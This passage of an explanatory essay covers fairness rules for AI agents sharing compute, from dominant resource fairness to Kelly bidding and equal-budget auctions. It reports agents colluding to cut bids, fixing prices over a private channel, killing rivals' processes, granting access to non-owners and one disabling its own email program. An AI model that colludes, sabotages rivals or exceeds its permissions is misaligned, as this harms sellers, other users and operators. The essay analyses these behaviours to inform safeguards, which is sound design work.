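Backoff is also easy to game, because an impatient agent can take the places that patient ones leave. The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue had no reason to slow down. A service can give agents a reason by counting refused requests against their quotas, or by charging for every attempt, as Base did with its minimum fee. Amazon Builders' Library describes a milder version, in which a program has a stock of retries that refills at a fixed rate. Amazon added this limit to its software kit for customers in 2016, but an agent that writes its own code can leave it out.

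### Dominant resource fairness

A token quota covers only one resource. A coding agent also needs processors to run tests and memory to hold files, and another agent may need them in very different proportions. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) introduced a rule of the same name for data centres. The rule extends max-min fairness to such cases by keeping users' shares of their dominant resources as equal as possible. A user's dominant resource is the one they hold the largest share of.

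In the original example, two users share 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, which is 1/9 of the processors and 2/9 of the memory, so A's dominant resource is memory. Each of user B's tasks needs 3 processors and 1 GB, which is 3/9 of the processors and 1/18 of the memory, so B's is processors. The next task always goes to the user with the smaller dominant share:

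| Next task goes to | A's share of memory | B's share of processors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2/9 | 0 |
| B | 2/9 | 3/9 |
| A | 4/9 | 3/9 |
| B | 4/9 | 6/9 |
| A | 6/9 | 6/9 |

At this point all nine processors are busy. A runs three tasks, B runs two, and each holds two-thirds of the resource it needs most. If they had split every resource equally instead, A would have had room for 2.25 tasks and B for 1.5, so both can run more tasks by sharing.

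Lying about one's needs doesn't help under this rule. If B claims to need 4 processors per task, its dominant share rises faster, and it ends up with room for only 1.5 tasks. Lying can help under the market rule that Ghodsi and colleagues use for comparison, in which each user starts with half of everything and trades at market prices. B then gets 55 percent of the processors if it is honest and 60 percent if it claims to need 2 GB of memory per task instead of 1. But the market uses the machines more fully, leaving no memory idle.

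People gamed such systems before AI agents existed. Ghodsi and colleagues mention a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who kept them busy enough, for example 80 percent of the time. Some users ran pointless loops to reach the target. An agent instructed to keep its machine could easily think of the same trick.

Ghodsi and colleagues tested dominant resource fairness on Amazon's cloud and in a simulation of a week of Facebook's data-processing jobs. In the simulation, jobs finished sooner than under a scheduler that handed out fixed slots. These jobs were ordinary programs, which don't look for loopholes. As with max-min fairness, a user with two accounts gets two shares. The rule also ignores how much tasks are worth, so an urgent repair gets no more than an overnight archive job.

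### Dividing capacity by bids

The Kelly mechanism, which the mathematician Frank Kelly proposed in 1997 for sharing network capacity, lets users show how much they value a resource. Each user submits a bid, pays it, and receives capacity in proportion:

dᵢ = C × wᵢ / (w₁ + w₂ + … )

Here C is the total capacity, wᵢ is user i's bid and dᵢ is the amount that user receives. The price per unit, p, is the sum of all bids divided by C. A user who bids $6 when the others bid $4 in total gets 60 percent of the capacity.

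This rule favours agents with more money, but an agent gains nothing by splitting into several accounts, since two bids of $3 buy as much as one bid of $6.

If users take the price as given, the mechanism produces the highest possible total value. But a large bidder may notice that raising its bid also raises the price of the capacity it already has. In *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*, Johari and Tsitsiklis (2004) worked out how much this costs. With C set to 1, a bidder that values each unit at v keeps raising its bid until:

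v(1 − d) = p

The factor 1 − d reflects the bidder's effect on the price, so a bidder that already holds most of the capacity has little reason to bid for more.

Suppose one bidder values each unit at 2 and another at 1. Their shares, d₁ and d₂, must then satisfy 2(1 − d₁) = 1 − d₂ and add up to 1, so the first bidder gets two-thirds and the second gets one-third. The total value is 2 × 2/3 + 1 × 1/3 = 5/3. Giving everything to the first bidder would produce the highest possible total, 2, so strategic bidding achieves 83 percent of the maximum.

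Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that the total value can't fall below 75 percent of the maximum, however many bidders there are. The example approaches this limit if we replace the second bidder with many tiny bidders who each value a unit at 1. The price is then 1, the first bidder buys half the capacity, and the total value is 1.5 out of a possible 2.

The proof assumes that each extra unit is worth no more than the one before. This doesn't hold for an agent that needs a processor for a full hour and can do nothing with 40 minutes.

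### What happened when language models bid

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents running on Gemini Pro played the Kelly mechanism. When instructed to maximise their own profit in the current round only, the agents settled on the bids that theory predicts for selfish players.

The instructions in another version covered ten rounds and included a "key insight" that if everybody cut their bids by the same factor, they would get the same capacity for less money. They also suggested signalling with a low bid and punishing opponents who took advantage. Two agents then cut their bids together. In one game, each started by bidding 0.5 and made a profit of 0.50. When one dropped its bid to 0.1 and the other to 0.2, even the lower bidder's profit rose, to 0.566. The lower bidder reasoned that if both bid 0.1, each would make 0.90.

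Yao and colleagues describe this as cooperation that approaches the best outcome for the group, but the group doesn't include the seller. The reported profits imply that both agents valued capacity at 2 per unit, so its total value was 2 however they divided it. Lower bids therefore only moved money from the seller to the bidders. Because both agents valued capacity equally, this game also can't test the 83 percent figure.

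The prompt explained to the agents how to collude. An operator can make collusion harder. With more than two agents, cooperation broke down when Yao and colleagues showed them only the total of all bids, although that is all an agent needs to work out its own profit. A provider could publish the price and keep individual bids secret. Inside one company, collusion may not matter if the bids are in a virtual currency, because cutting all of them by the same factor leaves every agent's share unchanged.

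### Removing the reward for speed

Under first come, first served, the fastest agent wins even if others would pay more or need the resource more. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions to end such races on stock exchanges. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then carry out all the trades in that batch at a single price.

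In the earlier latency race, the fastest rival bought a firm's shares at an out-of-date £10.00 when they were worth £10.01. In a batch auction, the firm usually has time to cancel its old offer. If it doesn't, the rivals' orders count equally and their bids push the price up to about £10.01, so the firm loses almost nothing. A rival that is 10 millionths of a second faster benefits only if the news comes in the last 10 millionths of a second of the interval, which has a chance of about one in 10,000.

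Filling all the orders in a group at a single price removes the advantage of coming first. Grouping alone isn't enough if position within the group still matters. Ethereum's blocks group transactions, for example, but bots still fought over places within them.

Many exchanges already open and close the day with an auction of this kind. But Aquilina and colleagues estimated the savings from ending the races without a trial of frequent batch auctions.

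A lottery could reduce the advantage of speed when AI agents race for a place in a class or a seat on a flight. A gym, for example, could accept requests for five minutes after it opens a class for booking and then draw lots. Agents could still improve their odds by submitting extra entries under false names, so the gym would have to check that each entry belongs to a different member. An auction would avoid that problem but give the places to whoever could pay most.

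### Equal budgets for every user

Rules based on bidding favour the rich unless everyone has the same amount to spend. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose giving each user an equal budget of a virtual currency. The users' agents would then bid for computing power, data, specialised tools or priority in the queue.

The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who judged such auctions by an "envy test", which is passed if no user would rather have another's purchases and remaining credits. Suppose two users start with 100 credits each. One has a large archive to process and pays 60 for ten hours of processor time tonight. The other has a customer waiting and pays 80 for the priority slot this afternoon. If neither would swap, the division is fair in Dworkin's sense, even though they received different things.

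Equal budgets don't make bidders equally skilled. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid better, and Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured a similar advantage. Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude agents trade their belongings. In some of the parallel runs, it randomly assigned each person's agent either Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, a large difference when the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

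The employees didn't seem to notice. They rated deals by the two models as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs preferred their results with Haiku. Complaints would therefore be a poor way to detect this kind of unfairness.

These agents haggled in open conversation. A sealed auction would give skilled negotiators less of an advantage, but it would still depend on agents knowing what their users want. In Anthropic's all-Opus run, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

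Fake identities are a more basic threat, because anyone who can register ten times gets ten budgets. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof of personhood, such as an iris scan or confirmation by other verified people. This would limit each person to one budget but wouldn't stop people from selling theirs. If users could also buy the virtual currency with ordinary money, the rich would regain their advantage. People without agents would have no say in the bidding.

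Agents could also collude by staying out of each other's auctions and using the credits they saved to outbid everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues want automatic monitors to flag suspected fraud and manipulation, a second automated layer to freeze accounts while it collects evidence, and people to decide the hardest cases. They also call for small-scale trials, such as managing a campus electricity grid or dividing water among farms.

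Auctions among agents already exist. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system at Harvard in which agents bid virtual money for a turn at a task and earn more if their work helps complete it. But this system rewards usefulness within a team, while the proposed economies are meant to settle conflicts between people.

| Rule | What it rewards | How to game it | Evidence so far |
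|---|---|---|---|
| Separate quotas | Having a reserved share | Open more accounts | Long use with ordinary software |
| Priority classes | Having an urgent label | Call everything urgent | Long use with ordinary software |
| Random waiting | Patience, if the service enforces it | Retry at once | Simulations and use at Amazon |
| Dominant resource fairness | Needing a mix that others don't | Open more accounts | Proofs, cloud tests and a simulation |
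| Kelly mechanism | Willingness to pay | Cut bids together | Proofs and a small test with AI agents |
| Batch auctions | Willingness to pay, not speed | Agree on bids | Estimates from trading records |
| Auctions from equal budgets | Wanting what others don't | Fake identities, better bargaining | A proposal, with one related experiment |

### Rules against interference

None of these rules is much use if an agent can shut down its rivals, and some give it a reason to. Under max-min fairness, a rival's unused share goes to the other agents, so an agent that ends the rival's process gets more capacity. It gains no capacity this way under fixed quotas that other agents can't use. Fixed quotas may therefore be worth using among agents that can reach each other's programs, even though they waste capacity at night.

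Making attacks impossible is better still. Separate user accounts on the operating system would probably have stopped the mathematics agents from ending each other's processes. A program that only manages access to a model can't protect agents' processes or files. Agyemang and colleagues note that the user still has to deal with two agents writing to the same file.

Narrow permissions also limit harm unrelated to rivals. *Agents of Chaos* reports eleven case studies in which agents gave access to people who weren't their owners, used resources without limit and changed files. One agent disabled its own email program because it had no tool for deleting a message.

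Isolation can't separate agents that have to change the same thing, like the three told to rewrite one backend. A lock could let only one of them make changes at a time. Whichever agent took the lock first would control the shared resource for a while, which is arbitrary but less damaging than sabotage. The lock would need to expire so that no agent could hold it forever.

Those agents also needed a way to find out about each other. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but warns that the forum's success depends on the agents' instructions and on how cooperative the model is. In one of its experiments, 45 agents with a shared forum searched for security flaws in software and specialised in different kinds of flaw. In the code that separate agents had also searched, the two groups found flaws at a similar cost, so the forum had no clear advantage there. The agents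 had the same goal, so the experiment provides little evidence about how rivals would behave.

A communication channel between agents can also do harm. In Anthropic's pricing game, agents used a private channel to fix prices. Agents that share a machine mainly need to announce which files and programs they are using. An operator can provide a public register for that, and keep a record of it, without giving competing sellers a place to discuss prices.

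When two orders conflict, a person should decide between them, because agents that negotiate a truce may give up what their users asked for. Nobody has tested whether telling agents to refer such conflicts to a person would prevent sabotage like that in the backend experiment. Agents would have to refer only some conflicts, because a person who receives 500 disputes a day will soon decide them without reading them.

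An agent that stops to ask about a disputed resource gives its rival time to finish. The system should therefore freeze the resource for both agents until somebody answers, while keeping a working version online. A losing agent could still raise a dispute just to delay the winner, unless the system penalizes false alarms.
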